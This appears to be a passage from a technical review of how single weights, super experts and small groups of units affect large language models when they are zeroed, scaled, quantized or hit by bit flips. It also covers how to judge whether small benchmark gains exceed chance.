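Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* that some of these models depend heavily on a few experts. They measured the largest output of every expert's down projection and looked for extreme values in the layers where massive activations form. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three such "super experts" among 6,144, one in each of layers 1, 2 and 3. Their largest outputs were 744, 540 and 430, while the next largest in the model was 63.5. Mixtral-8x7B has one super expert among 256,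 and DeepSeek-R1 has ten among 15,677.

Removing the three super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B eliminated its massive activations. Average accuracy over nine tests fell from 70.22% to 55.00%, and perplexity rose from 8.70 to 59.86. Removing three random experts instead gave an average of 70.36%, or 70.21% when they came from the same layers as the super experts. Removing Mixtral's single super expert lowered its average from 67.84% to 49.38%.

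An expert contains millions of weights, so these results do not show whether any single weight is essential. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a blog post for the company Ceramic, applied the spike search to each expert of several mixture-of-experts models. The search, adapted from Yu and colleagues' code, finds layers where the input and output of the down projection each contain a value above 50. All the models had candidate weights, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text when Wesel zeroed them. Its three super weights are in the three super experts that Su and colleagues had found.

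Some spikes appeared with the original demonstration prompt but disappeared when Wesel averaged over 100 varied prompts. A single prompt may therefore be less reliable for mixture-of-experts models than it was for OLMo-1B. In some cases, spikes remained after Wesel zeroed every candidate, so the search may have missed their source.

Wesel suggests that Qwen3-MoE is the exception because of how its developers spread the work among experts. Training usually penalizes a model for sending too many tokens to the same expert. Qwen3's developers calculated this penalty over the whole batch of training text instead of small portions, which may let experts specialize more and leave less redundancy. Wesel did not test this explanation, which would require training new models. The results for Mixtral and DeepSeek show that other models can also depend on a few experts, even if they do not depend on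 single weights.

This evidence is weaker than that from the experiments on whole experts. The post is a company publication, and its benchmark scores come from only 570 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, so each score has a margin of error of several percentage points. That margin hardly affects the finding that one model produced nonsense and the others did not.

In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a Qwen model's three super experts became almost inactive without any pruning. With one trained prefix before the input, each expert's largest output across 200 test texts was below 1. Their usual huge outputs therefore seem to depend on how the input begins, as expected if the first token normally triggers them.

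### Attention to the first token

In many transformers, attention heads give a large share of their attention to the first token, even when it means little. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Super activations usually occur at the first token too, so a super weight might sustain the sink, but published experiments have given conflicting results.

Yu and colleagues expected to find a connection between super weights and attention sinks but did not. When they removed the super weights, the attention sinks remained, although the quality of the model's output fell.

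Su and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen3-30B-A3B. After they pruned the super experts, attention to the first token fell by around 90% or more across the layers, measured as each head's relative drop and averaged over heads. They conclude that super experts cause the sinks and that pruning them harms the model because the sinks are lost. Wesel also observed less attention to the first token after zeroing only the individual super weights of Qwen3-MoE, and suggests that the relationship depends on the architecture.

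The size of the remaining activation could explain the difference. Yu and colleagues' intervention left a quarter of the super activation, whereas pruning all the super experts removed the massive activations. In the 2,048-channel example, an entry reduced to a quarter of its size keeps over 90% of its normalized value. Attention heads that respond to that entry could still attend to the first token, but they would receive the other channels at the wrong scale. The sink could then persist even though the model's predictions became much less accurate. Gradually reducing the super activation in the same model and measuring attention at each step would test this explanation.

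According to the 2026 survey *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Qwen3-Next uses gates in its attention blocks to reduce attention sinks, while GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash have a learned bias that absorbs the excess attention. The models in the zeroing experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and most lack these features, so later models may depend less on their super weights.

### Units that matter only together

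Zeroing one weight at a time can miss parts of a model that substitute for each other. *House of Cards* (2024) gave an early sign that small groups of weights matter. It examined the neurons with the largest values at the start-of-text token. Zeroing the rows of weights that feed the top five neurons did much more damage than zeroing every other row in the same matrices, even though the other rows contain thousands of times more weights. Zeroing the top rows also disrupted Llama-3 models with 70 billion and 405 billion weights.

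Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest group of units whose removal makes a model collapse. They call a unit of any attention or feed-forward matrix a "neuron", but "unit" is clearer because most of the critical ones belong to the down projection and are not the hidden neurons that feed it.

Their search adds random noise to the embedded input text 100 times and ranks the units by how much their activations change. They then set the units' activations to zero in that order, zeroing one more unit each time, until the perplexity is at least ten times its original value. All 21 models they tested reached that threshold. Six models, including one with 72 billion weights, needed only three units, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct needed 45.

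The effect on perplexity varied enormously between models. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, perplexity on WikiText-103 rose from 7.40 to 101. In Gemma-7B, masking three units raised it from 9.98 to about 6 × 10²¹. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary gives a perplexity equal to the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The masked Gemma did far worse than that because it assigned almost no probability to the tokens that came next.

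To find out whether the units act together, Qin and colleagues masked every combination of the four critical units in each of two models:

| Number of units masked | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.92 | 13.47 |
| 1 | 18.12–18.48 | 13.44–13.67 |
| 2 | 18.98–19.68 | 13.86–14.19 |
| 3 | 22.69–24.85 | 15.39–30.22 |
| 4 | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

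Any one of the four units can keep either model from collapsing, which fits the earlier test for redundancy.

The jump is also far too large for the second-order estimate. At a minimum of the loss, that estimate implies that masking four units together raises the loss by at most four times the sum of their separate increases. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the separate increases total 0.09, so the limit is 0.36, but masking all four units together raises the loss by 11.4.

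Qin and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for the capital of France. With two of its three critical units masked, the model still ranked "Paris" first, with a probability of 0.46. When they masked all three, the probability fell to 0.000005 and "Paris" dropped to 30,698th place.

The critical units do not seem to result from one particular input or from chat training. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the search found three critical units for each of 16 texts in five languages. Masking the three units found in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also raised the base model's perplexity from 5.50 to 51,351. Qin and colleagues got almost the same results at three levels of numerical precision, which rules out rounding errors as the cause.

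They argue that catastrophic failure is specific to the down projection, but their figures support only the weaker claim that it takes fewer masked units there. Masking the 1,000 highest-ranked units of other feed-forward matrices raised the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 13.47 to 498. They describe this damage as mild, although it is well past their tenfold threshold.

These results are also relevant to the models that were unharmed in Subramanian and colleagues' replication. Masking 11 units in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is in both studies, raised its perplexity from 12.37 to 401. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B also collapsed, so all three models can fail after very small changes. However, none of the four critical units in either Llama model was essential by itself, so these models may have no super weight whose removal alone would make them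 collapse.

*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast when whole channels are removed. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion model, which fills in hidden words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Its channel 3848 has values up to five times as large as those of the next-largest channel at every position in the text, and removing it made the model repeat itself whatever the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B has several channels of similar size, and removing the largest lowered accuracy only slightly on a small set of math problems. Removing a channel is a much bigger change than removing a weight, but here too the model was most fragile where one component was much larger than the rest.

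### When accuracy hides the damage

In OLMo-7B, zeroing two super weights multiplied perplexity by about 4,400, but ARC-Easy accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The model kept almost three-quarters of its advantage over guessing, which would score 25%. OLMo-1B kept only about 6% of its advantage, although its perplexity rose by a slightly smaller factor.

Subramanian and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in OLMo-7B's accuracy to its larger capacity. Size cannot be the whole explanation, since Mistral-7B is similar in size and its accuracy fell to chance after one weight was set to zero. Subramanian and colleagues also zeroed only two of the four super weights that Yu and colleagues list for OLMo-7B, and the other two may have preserved some of its ability.

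A multiple-choice test can fail to show a large loss because it only compares the options with one another. A 4,400-fold rise in perplexity means the average log-probability of the correct next token falls by about 8.4. If the log-probability of every answer option also falls by 8.4, their ranking stays the same, and so does the score. But when the model writes freely, stopwords or meaningless tokens may be more probable than any of the options.

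When Wesel removed the super weights from Qwen3-MoE, the model still scored better than guessing on MMLU, where Wesel compared only the probabilities of the letters A to D, but in conversation it produced strings of repeated symbols. The published examples exaggerate this somewhat because Wesel used a sampling temperature of 2.0, which makes improbable tokens much more likely. At ordinary temperatures, the model often ended its message immediately.

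Perplexity can also rise only slightly when a model is severely damaged. When Su and colleagues removed DeepSeek-R1's ten super experts, its perplexity rose from 3.33 to 5.18, but its average score on five difficult tests of science, mathematics and programming fell from 75.64% to 1.81%. The model writes out its reasoning in these tests, so each mistake becomes part of the input for the next token. Perplexity is measured on text written by people, where a wrong prediction does not change the words that follow. With its super experts removed, Qwen3-30B-A3B repeated itself until it reached the length limit on nearly every problem in one mathematics test.

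How much accuracy the model lost when its three super experts were removed depended heavily on the test. On ARC-Easy, accuracy fell only from 79.50% to 76.05%. On GSM8K, where the model must write out a solution, it fell from 89.61% to 42.38%. On Math-500, a harder set of problems that the model attempted in its long reasoning mode, it fell from 88.0% to 1.4%.

Tests of free writing can instead overstate the loss of knowledge if they require a particular answer format. Qin and colleagues report scores of exactly zero on seven benchmarks for three masked models with about 70 billion weights each. Two of those benchmarks are multiple-choice, so random guessing would have earned some points. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, the model had to write exactly "The answer is (X)", and on several other benchmarks the scoring rejected incoherent replies before checking the answer. The zeros show that the models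 could no longer write usable answers, but comparing the probabilities they assigned to the options might still have revealed some intact knowledge.

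## Multiplying one weight by other factors

Setting a super weight to zero tests only one scaling factor. Yu and colleagues scaled super weights by factors from 0.0 to 3.0 in several models besides Llama-7B, using the same seven tests. In each of the four models whose scores they tabulate, at least one factor gave a slightly higher average than the unaltered model.

### The curve from 0 to 3

Llama-7B's accuracy is about 35% at s = 0, a few points above guessing, and 70.1% at s = 1. According to a summary of Yu and colleagues' paper on the research blog of Graphcore, a chip company, factors between 1 and 2 usually improve accuracy, and factors outside that range reduce it. The curve is nearly flat where amplification helps, since Llama-7B's best average accuracy is 70.51%, about 0.4 percentage points higher than at s = 1.

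The effect of normalization described earlier may be why the model tolerates doubling the weight but not removing it. Since the weight supplies about three-quarters of the super activation, scaling the weight by s should change the super activation to 0.25 + 0.75s times its usual size, and the other channels by roughly the inverse:

| Scaling factor s | Super activation, relative to normal | Other channels after normalization, relative to normal |
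|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.38 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.40 |

These estimates apply only to the tokens where the spike occurs.

The second-order estimate of the loss fails badly over this range. The estimate is a parabola, so it is symmetrical about its minimum. Zeroing the super weight raised the loss on WikiText-2 by 5.36, so if the minimum were near s = 1, doubling the weight would raise the loss by about as much and ruin the model. If the minimum were at s = 1.5, the model would not collapse until s = 3, but scaling the weight by 1.5 would have to lower the loss by 0.67 and the perplexity from 5.67 to 2.9. That is not credible for a change that raises accuracy by less than half a point. The true loss curve must be much steeper below s = 1 than above it. Yu and colleagues report only accuracy for the amplified models,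 so it is unknown whether the loss falls when accuracy rises.

### Gains and losses on each test

| Model | Average accuracy, unaltered (%) | Average accuracy, best factor (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 70.12 | 70.51 | 0.39 |
| Llama-13B | 72.39 | 72.49 | 0.10 |
| Llama-30B | 75.27 | 75.33 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.05 | 74.09 | 0.04 |

Yu and colleagues call the improvement minuscule, but they are surprised that it appears so consistently when they change only one number out of billions. Their directory lists two super weights for Llama-13B and three for Llama-30B, so they presumably scaled more than one weight in those models.

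The factor used for each model was the one that gave the highest average accuracy on these same seven tests, and the paper's text and tables don't list the chosen factors. This method favours a positive result because the unaltered model is one point on the curve. The highest point can't be below it, and random variation between factors would usually put the highest point slightly above it.

The averages combine gains on some tests with losses on others. The changes, in percentage points, are:

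| Test | Llama-7B | Llama-13B | Llama-30B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | +0.08 | +0.34 | −0.35 | −0.51 |
| ARC-Easy | +0.34 | −0.17 | +0.12 | +0.13 |
| HellaSwag | −0.17 | −0.14 | −0.13 | +0.16 |
| LAMBADA | +0.58 | +0.43 | +0.09 | +0.30 |
| PIQA | 0.00 | −0.17 | +0.32 | −0.26 |
| SciQ | +0.80 | +0.30 | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| WinoGrande | +1.10 | +0.08 | +0.32 | +0.40 |

Of the 28 scores, 18 rose, eight fell and two stayed the same. LAMBADA and WinoGrande were the only benchmarks on which all four models improved. Yu and colleagues write that accuracy on PIQA stayed the same or fell slightly, but in Llama-30B it rose by 0.32 points, as much as accuracy on WinoGrande did.

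WinoGrande accounts for 40% of Llama-7B's total gain. The version of the test set that Subramanian and colleagues use has 1,267 questions, so Llama-7B's gain of 1.10 points means 14 more correct answers, and Llama-13B's gain of 0.08 points means one more.

Zeroing the super weight makes stopwords more probable, so enlarging it may make them less probable. This could plausibly explain the improvement on LAMBADA, where the missing last word of a passage is usually a meaningful word such as a name or a noun. A model that assigned less probability to stopwords would predict that word correctly more often. Yu and colleagues did not publish the token probabilities for factors above 1 that are needed to check this.

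Nobody appears to have published a later sweep of a single weight in a newer model. The nearest experiment, by Subramanian and colleagues, scaled changes made during further training and left the super weights unchanged. They trained a small set of additional weights for the attention blocks of OLMo-1B, then took the updates whose coordinates matched those of large down-projection weights and multiplied them by factors from 0 to 1. Accuracy on ARC-Easy stayed between 66.46% and 66.88%. Because the attention matrices are separate from the down projection, the shared coordinates have no special meaning there, and the result is little evidence of how scaling a super weight affects accuracy.

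### Models stored with four bits per weight

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Yu and colleagues repeated the sweep on Llama models quantized by rounding to the nearest value. This method divides a matrix into blocks and replaces every weight in a block with the closest of a few evenly spaced values. For N bits, they give the spacing as

Δ = (max − min) / (2^(N−1) − 1)

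where max and min are the largest and smallest weights in the block. With four bits the divisor is 7. If the weights in a block range from −0.1 to 0.1, the spacing is 0.029. If the block also contains a weight of 2.0, the spacing grows to 0.3, and every other weight becomes either −0.1 or 0.2. One outlier can thus spoil the precision of its whole block. It has 63 neighbours in a block of 8 × 8 weights and 4,095 in a block of 64 × 64.

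| Model | Block size | Unquantized average (%) | Quantized average (%) | Quantized and amplified (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 8 × 8 | 70.12 | 69.59 | 69.88 | 0.29 |
| Llama-13B | 8 × 8 | 72.39 | 72.09 | 72.13 | 0.04 |
| Llama-30B | 8 × 8 | 75.27 | 74.93 | 75.16 | 0.23 |
| Llama-7B | 64 × 64 | 70.12 | 66.19 | 67.54 | 1.35 |
| Llama-13B | 64 × 64 | 72.39 | 71.86 | 72.07 | 0.21 |
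| Llama-30B | 64 × 64 | 75.27 | 73.88 | 74.04 | 0.16 |

Llama-7B with the larger blocks gained 1.35 points, by far the most in any of the sweeps. Rounding had lowered this model's accuracy by 3.93 points, and amplifying the super weight recovered about a third of that loss.

Amplification may repair some of the damage from rounding. Rounding alters the weights that compute the value of neuron 7003, which the super weight multiplies. If that value became smaller, a larger super weight could compensate. Amplification might also help by weakening the other channels, and the rounding errors in them, at the tokens where the spike occurs. It probably does not help by restoring a shrunken super weight. The largest and smallest weights in a block are always among the permitted values, so rounding leaves the super weight unchanged if it is the most extreme weight in its block.

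The remaining results give this hypothesis little support. With 64 × 64 blocks, Llama-30B lost 1.39 points to rounding and regained only 0.16 from amplification, while Llama-13B lost 0.53 and regained 0.21. With 8 × 8 blocks, amplification helped Llama-7B and Llama-13B less than it had helped their unquantized versions. Yu and colleagues do not say whether they multiplied the weight before or after rounding. If they multiplied it before, the larger super weight would have widened the spacing for its neighbours. A direct test would measure the super activation before and after quantization and check whether the best factor restores its original size.

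The paper's main quantization method instead addresses the loss of precision in neighbouring weights. It clips the outliers in each block, including the super weight, rounds the clipped weights, and then restores the super weight to its original 16-bit value. As block size increases, accuracy falls more slowly under this method than under ordinary rounding, even though the super weight's scaling factor remains exactly 1.

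### The factor of twelve in AWQ

AWQ, a widely used quantization method, searches for a scaling factor for each input channel of a matrix. Yu and colleagues found that AWQ multiplies Llama-7B's super weight by 12. The method is designed to preserve accuracy, yet this factor is four times the largest in their sweep, where factors above 2 already lowered accuracy.

The two operations are different. AWQ multiplies the weight by 12 before rounding and divides the value that enters it by 12. The product stays the same apart from rounding errors:

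(12 × w) × (x / 12) = w × x

In Yu and colleagues' sweep, nothing else changes to compensate, so the product itself becomes s times as large.

AWQ's scaling reduces the effect of rounding. Suppose a neuron has the value 100, its weight is 0.021, and weights must be rounded to multiples of 0.03. The product should be 2.1, but the weight rounds to 0.03 and gives 3.0. Multiplying the weight by 12 gives 0.252, which rounds to 0.24. The neuron's value is divided by 12 to compensate, giving 8.33, and the product is then 2.0. This example assumes that the spacing between permitted values stays the same, but the spacing widens when the enlarged weight is the most extreme in its group. AWQ therefore searches for a factor that balances the smaller error in one channel against larger errors in the others.

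Yu and colleagues take the factor of 12 as further evidence that the super weight is important, but the factor could be due as much to the value of neuron 7003 as to this weight. AWQ applies one factor to a neuron's whole column in the down projection, and neuron 7003 has a huge value at some tokens, which magnifies rounding errors anywhere in its column. The factor is also not evidence that the model would work better with a larger super weight.

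### Bit flips as accidental scaling

Hardware faults can scale weights by much larger factors. Radiation or a worn component occasionally flips a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Language models often store their weights in bfloat16, a format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits, called the mantissa. As Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) explain in *RangeGuard*, the value is usually

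x = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction)

Flipping the sign bit multiplies the weight by −1. When exponent bit k is 1, it adds 2^k to the exponent, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^(2^k), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the weight by the same number. The exceptions are flips that make the exponent bits all 0 or all 1, because the format reserves those patterns for zero, extremely small numbers, infinity and invalid results.

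A weight of about 0.02 has the exponent 121, or 01111001 in binary. Flipping one of its bits has these effects:

| Bit | Scaling factor |
|---|---|
| Sign | −1 |
| Exponent bit 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| Exponent bit 6 | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Exponent bit 5 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Exponent bit 4 | 0.000015 |
| Exponent bit 3 | 0.004 |
| Exponent bit 2 | 16 |
| Exponent bit 1 | 4 |
| Exponent bit 0 | 0.5 |
| Any fraction bit | 0.80 to 1.39 |

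If a weight's size is between about 0.008 and 1, flipping any one of four of its eight exponent bits practically sets it to zero, and only flipping the top bit makes it enormous. Random bit flips therefore multiply weights by factors that no deliberate sweep has tried, although they mostly hit ordinary weights.

Ko and colleagues flipped bits at random in Llama-3.2-1B, one bit position at a time, and measured its accuracy on ARC-Easy in 100 trials per error rate. Errors in the sign and fraction bits had no significant effect until about one value in 100,000 was wrong. Errors in the top exponent bit were far more harmful. Accuracy fell close to chance in ten of the 100 trials with an average of 1.5 flips per trial, and in one of the 100 trials with an average of 0.15. If the number of flips varies randomly around these averages, both results imply that about 7% of top-bit flips made the model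 collapse, though the second estimate is based on only one collapse.

Ko and colleagues count about one billion weights and 156 billion activations, so more than 99% of these flips must have hit activations rather than weights. The experiment shows which scaling factors are dangerous, but it gives little information about how often scaling a stored weight causes a collapse.

The top exponent bit was also the most harmful one to flip in a study of float16, a format with five exponent bits. Flipping it changes a value by a factor of up to 65,536. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped bits in the activations of Phi-3.5-mini while it read yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ test. The model answered 84.00% of the questions correctly with no bits flipped and 62.79% with the top exponent bit flipped. For the other bit positions, they report accuracies between 80.46% and 92.89%.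 The 92.89% figure may be a misprint, because it is almost nine points higher than the accuracy with no bits flipped.

Flips at random positions lowered accuracy from 84.00% to 82.71%, which suggests that flips of the top exponent bit cause nearly all the loss. A random flip hits this bit one time in 16, and a sixteenth of the 21-point drop from flipping it every time is 1.3 points, almost exactly the loss measured.

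Huang and colleagues do not break down accuracy by bit position for stored weights. Flipping one bit in a random weight while the model read the prompt lowered Phi-3.5-mini's average over 13 tests from about 65.5% to 64.0%. Flipping two bits in the same weight lowered it to 61.9%. Two flips are twice as likely as one to include the top exponent bit, so a drop roughly twice as large is consistent with that bit being responsible.

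In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) flipped two random bits in one stored weight before each run. They grouped wrong outputs by the higher of the two bits and did not report accuracy for each bit position. On GSM8K, the top exponent bit accounted for the largest share of wrong answers in both Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B. In every run that produced repeated or meaningless tokens, the higher bit was either the top exponent bit or the sign bit. The sign bit may not have caused these failures, since a run in the sign-bit group could also have flipped the top exponent bit.

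About 13% of the outputs after these weight faults contained repeated or meaningless tokens. Two random bits out of 16 include the top exponent bit 12.5% of the time, and flipping that bit multiplies almost any weight by about 10³⁸. Because the two percentages are close, this multiplication probably ruins the text almost every time. Faults in activations produced such tokens in only about 1% of outputs. Sun, Coalson and colleagues say the difference arises because a faulty weight affects every token, while a faulty activation at first affects only one.

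A random fault can raise a model's score. Faults in activations considerably improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. This does not show that the original values were wrong. Sun, Coalson and colleagues used only 100 questions from each multiple-choice test, which makes chance improvements more likely.

*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports a similar dependence on bit position for faults in GPU instructions. In 500 trials for each position, the two highest of 32 bits were the most sensitive, and the lowest 13 had little effect. But instructions also calculate memory addresses, so many of these faults do not scale a number.

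Bit flips do much less harm to a model with quantized weights. When Sun, Coalson and colleagues flipped two bits in a weight of Qwen2.5-7B stored with four or eight bits, the model kept nearly 100% of its normal accuracy on four multiple-choice tests. These formats store a weight as a small whole number on a fixed scale, so flipping bits can't make it extremely large.

These experiments provide almost no evidence about super weights. Sun, Coalson and colleagues injected more than 13 million faults in total, but even if every fault had hit a random weight in the same model with seven billion weights, the chance of hitting a particular one would have been about 0.2%. A flip in exponent bits 3 to 6 can remove nearly all of an ordinary weight's value without much effect on the model. The same flip in a super weight of typical size would effectively set it to zero.

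## Whether the small gains exceed chance

Llama-7B averages 70.12% on the seven tests as released and 70.51% with its super weight enlarged by the best factor. The testing software always takes the option with the highest log-probability, so neither score involves randomness, and the enlarged weight did produce more correct answers on these questions. Chance still matters because the unaltered model might have scored higher on a different set of questions written in the same way.

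Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an unlimited supply of similar ones. The standard error of a score is the typical distance between that score and the score the model would get on the whole supply. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, describes two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. This gap is not reliable evidence that the second model is better, even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, because such counts typically vary by about five from one set of 100 questions to another.

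### The gain counted in questions

Yu and colleagues published percentages, but we can calculate the number of correct answers from the standard sizes of the seven tests. These sizes fit the published scores. On WinoGrande, for example, the paper's two scores of 70.01% and 71.11% match 887 and 901 correct answers out of 1,267.

| Test | Questions | Correct, unaltered | Correct, amplified | Change | Effect on the average (points) |
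|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 490 | 491 | +1 | +0.01 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 1,789 | 1,797 | +8 | +0.05 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 5,717 | 5,700 | −17 | −0.02 |
| LAMBADA | 5,153 | 3,788 | 3,818 | +30 | +0.08 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 1,446 | 1,446 | 0 | 0.00 |
| SciQ | 1,000 | 946 | 954 | +8 | +0.11 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 887 | 901 | +14 | +0.16 |
| All | 22,848 | 15,063 | 15,107 | +44 | +0.39 |

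The net gain is 44 correct answers out of 22,848 questions, or 0.19%. The published average rises by twice as much because it gives every test equal weight, so one SciQ question counts as much as ten HellaSwag questions. WinoGrande and SciQ contain 10% of the questions but account for about 70% of the rise.

The same conversion gives a net gain of 29 correct answers for Mistral-7B, nine for Llama-13B and only one for Llama-30B, even though Llama-30B's average rose by 0.06 points, more than Mistral-7B's.

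### Standard errors with and without pairing

The standard error of an accuracy p on a test with n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). On WinoGrande this is √(0.70 × 0.30/1,267), or 1.29 percentage points. The standard error of the seven-test average is the square root of the sum of the squared individual errors, divided by seven, or 0.37 points. If the two versions of Llama-7B had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between them would be √2 times larger, or 0.52 points. A gain of 0.39 points would then be unremarkable, because it is less than one standard error.

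Both versions answered the same questions, however, and Miller recommends comparing them question by question. An answer that turns right counts as +1, one that turns wrong as −1, and all the others as 0. A hard question lowers both scores and cancels out of the difference. If a share f of the answers changes and the net gain is small, the standard error of the difference on one test is approximately √(f/n). For the average of the seven tests it is

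SE = (1/7) × √(f/n₁ + f/n₂ + ... + f/n₇)

assuming the same f on each test. The result depends heavily on f:

| Share of answers that change | Standard error (points) | Gain of 0.39 in standard errors | Chance of a difference this large in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 4.4 | 0.001% |
| 3% | 0.15 | 2.5 | 1% |
| 5% | 0.20 | 2.0 | 5% |
| 10% | 0.28 | 1.4 | 17% |

Yu and colleagues do not report how many answers changed, so we cannot tell from their paper which row applies. The scores give only a minimum, which for WinoGrande is 14 changed answers (1.1%).

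*Accuracy is Not All You Need* offers a rough guide because it counts changed answers on six of the seven tests. Running Llama-2-7B-chat with eight-bit weights and activations changed between 1.7% (HellaSwag) and 5.0% (WinoGrande) of the answers. With those rates, and an assumed 1% to 3% for SciQ, the seventh test, the formula gives a standard error of 0.15 to 0.17 points. It is therefore reasonable to assume that 3% of answers change on every test, although enlarging a super weight could change more or fewer answers than running the model in eight bits does.

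Pairing helps most when the two models are nearly identical. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single score, which would be 0.37 points here. Most of those pairs were separately developed models, and two copies that differ in one weight should agree on far more questions.

Even at 3%, the strength of the evidence depends on how one weights the tests. About 686 answers would change, 365 for the better and 321 for the worse. The standard error of the net count is √686, or 26 answers, so the gain of 44 is only 1.7 standard errors. Averaging the tests with equal weight gives a stronger result because the largest percentage gains happened to be on two of the smallest tests.

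### Changes that cancel out

A disturbance can correct nearly as many answers as it spoils, even though a right answer can turn into any of several wrong ones and a wrong answer has only one way to become right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* attributes this to models tending to have smaller margins on the questions they get wrong, which makes those answers change more easily. When Llama-2-7B-chat ran at 8-bit precision on MMLU, 7.9% of its wrong answers changed, compared with 4.7% of its right ones.

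*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested reward models, which score other models' answers, before and after quantization. Quantizing one model, based on Llama-3.2-1B, to four-bit weights changed 119 of its 2,985 decisions. Sixty became worse and 59 became better, so its accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) found that gains and losses also largely offset each other after larger changes to a model. It compared successive versions of models with seven to eight billion weights and found reliable changes on 21% of the questions after a minor update and 28% after a new generation.

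Very small disturbances can change some answers. Felicio explains that the gap between the two leading tokens' scores shifts in proportion to the disturbance, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far all the probabilities have moved, grows with the square of the disturbance. Halving a small disturbance therefore roughly halves the number of changed decisions but divides the divergence by four. Rounding also creates exact ties. In 16-bit arithmetic, the two leading tokens tied at a median of 1.16% of positions, and these ties accounted for most of the changes under the smallest disturbances.

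*Accuracy is Not All You Need* had a different purpose, but it also provides a comparison for the super-weight sweep. One of its treatments stores the weights of five chat models in eight bits using GPTQ, a quantization method designed to preserve a model's behaviour. Across six tests, this raised 20 of the 30 scores, lowered six and left four unchanged, a similar balance to the 18 rises among 28 scores in the super-weight sweep. The six-test average rose in three of the five models, by 0.04, 0.10 and 0.26 points, which is within the range that Yu and colleagues found. These gains came without any search for the best setting, and there is no reason to think that rounding a model's weights makes it more capable.

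Two versions of a model can have similar average loss and still answer many questions differently. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 76.8 million weights for 5,000 steps. They copied it at step 2,000, added random noise with a relative size of 10⁻⁵ to the copy's weights, and trained both versions for another 200 steps on identical batches of text. Their losses on other text remained close, but the two versions gave different answers to 16.2% of the questions in PIQA, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy. On a sample of 200 PIQA questions, 28 answers changed while accuracy stayed at 56.0%.

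Further training amplified the difference behind the 16.2% figure, and Liu and colleagues had chosen an especially sensitive moment, so changing a finished model's weights by 10⁻⁵ would not necessarily alter a sixth of its answers. The same noise at step 4,000 changed none of the 200 PIQA answers. The model was also barely better than guessing on PIQA, so many of its answers were probably near-ties. In the larger OLMo-1B, similar experiments changed between 0.23% and 1.48% of the answers, depending on the test and the length of further training. A scaling experiment avoids this amplification if the model is not trained further. If training continues after a weight is scaled, the comparison should include a copy of the model that received an equally small random change.

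### Choosing the best of many factors

The calculations so far treat the scaling factor as fixed in advance. But Yu and colleagues picked the highest-scoring factor after seeing the results, so a gain could appear even without a real effect.

Suppose that scaling had no real effect and that the sweep's K scores, including the original, differed only by independent noise. The original would then have a 1/K chance of being the highest. The highest score would exceed the original by c × τ on average, where c is the expected maximum of K standard normal variables and τ is the standard deviation of the noise in each score. A paired standard error of 0.15 points is the standard deviation of the difference between two scores, so τ is 0.15/√2, or about 0.11 points.

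| Number of scores K | c | Expected gain from selection (points) | Chance of finding an improvement in all four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.13 | 41% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.17 | 66% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.20 | 81% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.22 | 87% |

Even if amplification did nothing, a search over 20 factors would usually find, for every model, at least one factor that improved accuracy. The last column is calculated as if the four models were independent, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure.

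Assuming independent noise exaggerates the effect of selection. Factors of 1.50 and 1.51 change nearly the same answers, so testing both is only slightly more likely to produce a gain by chance than testing one. Adding more factors between them soon stops raising the expected maximum.

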